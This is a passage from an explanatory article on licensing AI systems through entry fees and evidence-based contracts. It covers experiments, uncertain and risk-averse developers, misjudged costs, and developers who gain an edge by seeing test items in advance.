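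The second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. A model trained in the usual way tends to rely on the background, and the regulator wanted to exclude such a model. The entry fee was 15 and the largest possible licence was 250. A model trained to rely less on backgrounds reached the maximum licence, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. But the regulator had built its prohibited set from the same ordinary model mixed with random guessing, so the result does not show how well the method would catch an unfamiliar bad model.

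In the third, the regulator limited the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions to 0.6. Developers with a true difference of 0.5 met this limit but did not enter. Developers entered only when their true difference was about 0.45 or lower. The statistic used in the licence overstates the difference, giving 0.58 when the true value is 0.5, so developers at 0.5 had too little margin to recover their fee.

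### Developers who are unsure or cautious

The entry condition deters developers who know their systems are bad, but many developers will be unsure. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 99 per cent chance of being below the standard. With a false-approval rate of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance that a good system passes, its chance of approval is 5.75 per cent. In a $200 million market, that chance is worth an expected $11.5 million, so the developer pays the $10 million and enters. If every applicant were like this one, 86 per cent of the approved systems would be below the standard.

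The approver can still learn something from a developer's decision to enter. A developer who cares only about expected profit enters only if its overall chance of approval is at least C/R. The chance that its system is bad and passes is at most α, so the chance that an approved system is bad is at most αR/C. In this market, reducing the false-approval rate to 1 per cent would limit that chance to 20 per cent. Shi and colleagues prove a tighter limit and extend it to developers who dislike risk and to markets of uncertain value. The limit assumes that developers judge their own chances correctly. An overconfident developer may enter even when its true chance of approval is below C/R, which leaves only the test to screen out a bad system.

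Risk aversion keeps out some bad systems, but it also keeps out good ones. Suppose a company has $50 million and values money logarithmically, so each doubling of its wealth matters equally. In the same market, it would enter only if it had at least a 12 per cent chance of approval, compared with 5 per cent for a company that cared only about expected profit. A large entry fee therefore deters small companies most. Singh and colleagues warn that their approach could strengthen large, established firms.

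### Wrong costs and misleading tests

If the approver underestimates how much a developer gains from approval, its threshold will be too loose to deter developers from submitting failing systems. A licence that caps profit avoids this error only if the cap covers everything the developer gains, including a higher share price or a lead over its rivals.

An entry fee may also fail to deter weak candidates if developers can obtain the test items in advance. They can then test many variants privately and pay the fee only for one they already know will pass. The approver therefore needs new items for each official test.

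Systematic error does more damage to contracts whose rewards grow with the evidence. Suppose a system passes 80 per cent of tasks in use, which is too low to be acceptable, but practice on similar items raises its pass rate on the test to 85 per cent. The $1 bet then grows by about 3 per cent per task on average. Unless the licence's value is capped, it is worth on average 22 times its fee after 100 tasks and about 470 times after 200. To remove this profit, the approver would have to make the bet fair at 85 per cent on the test. That would also deter a developer whose system passes 84 per cent of tasks both on the test and in use.
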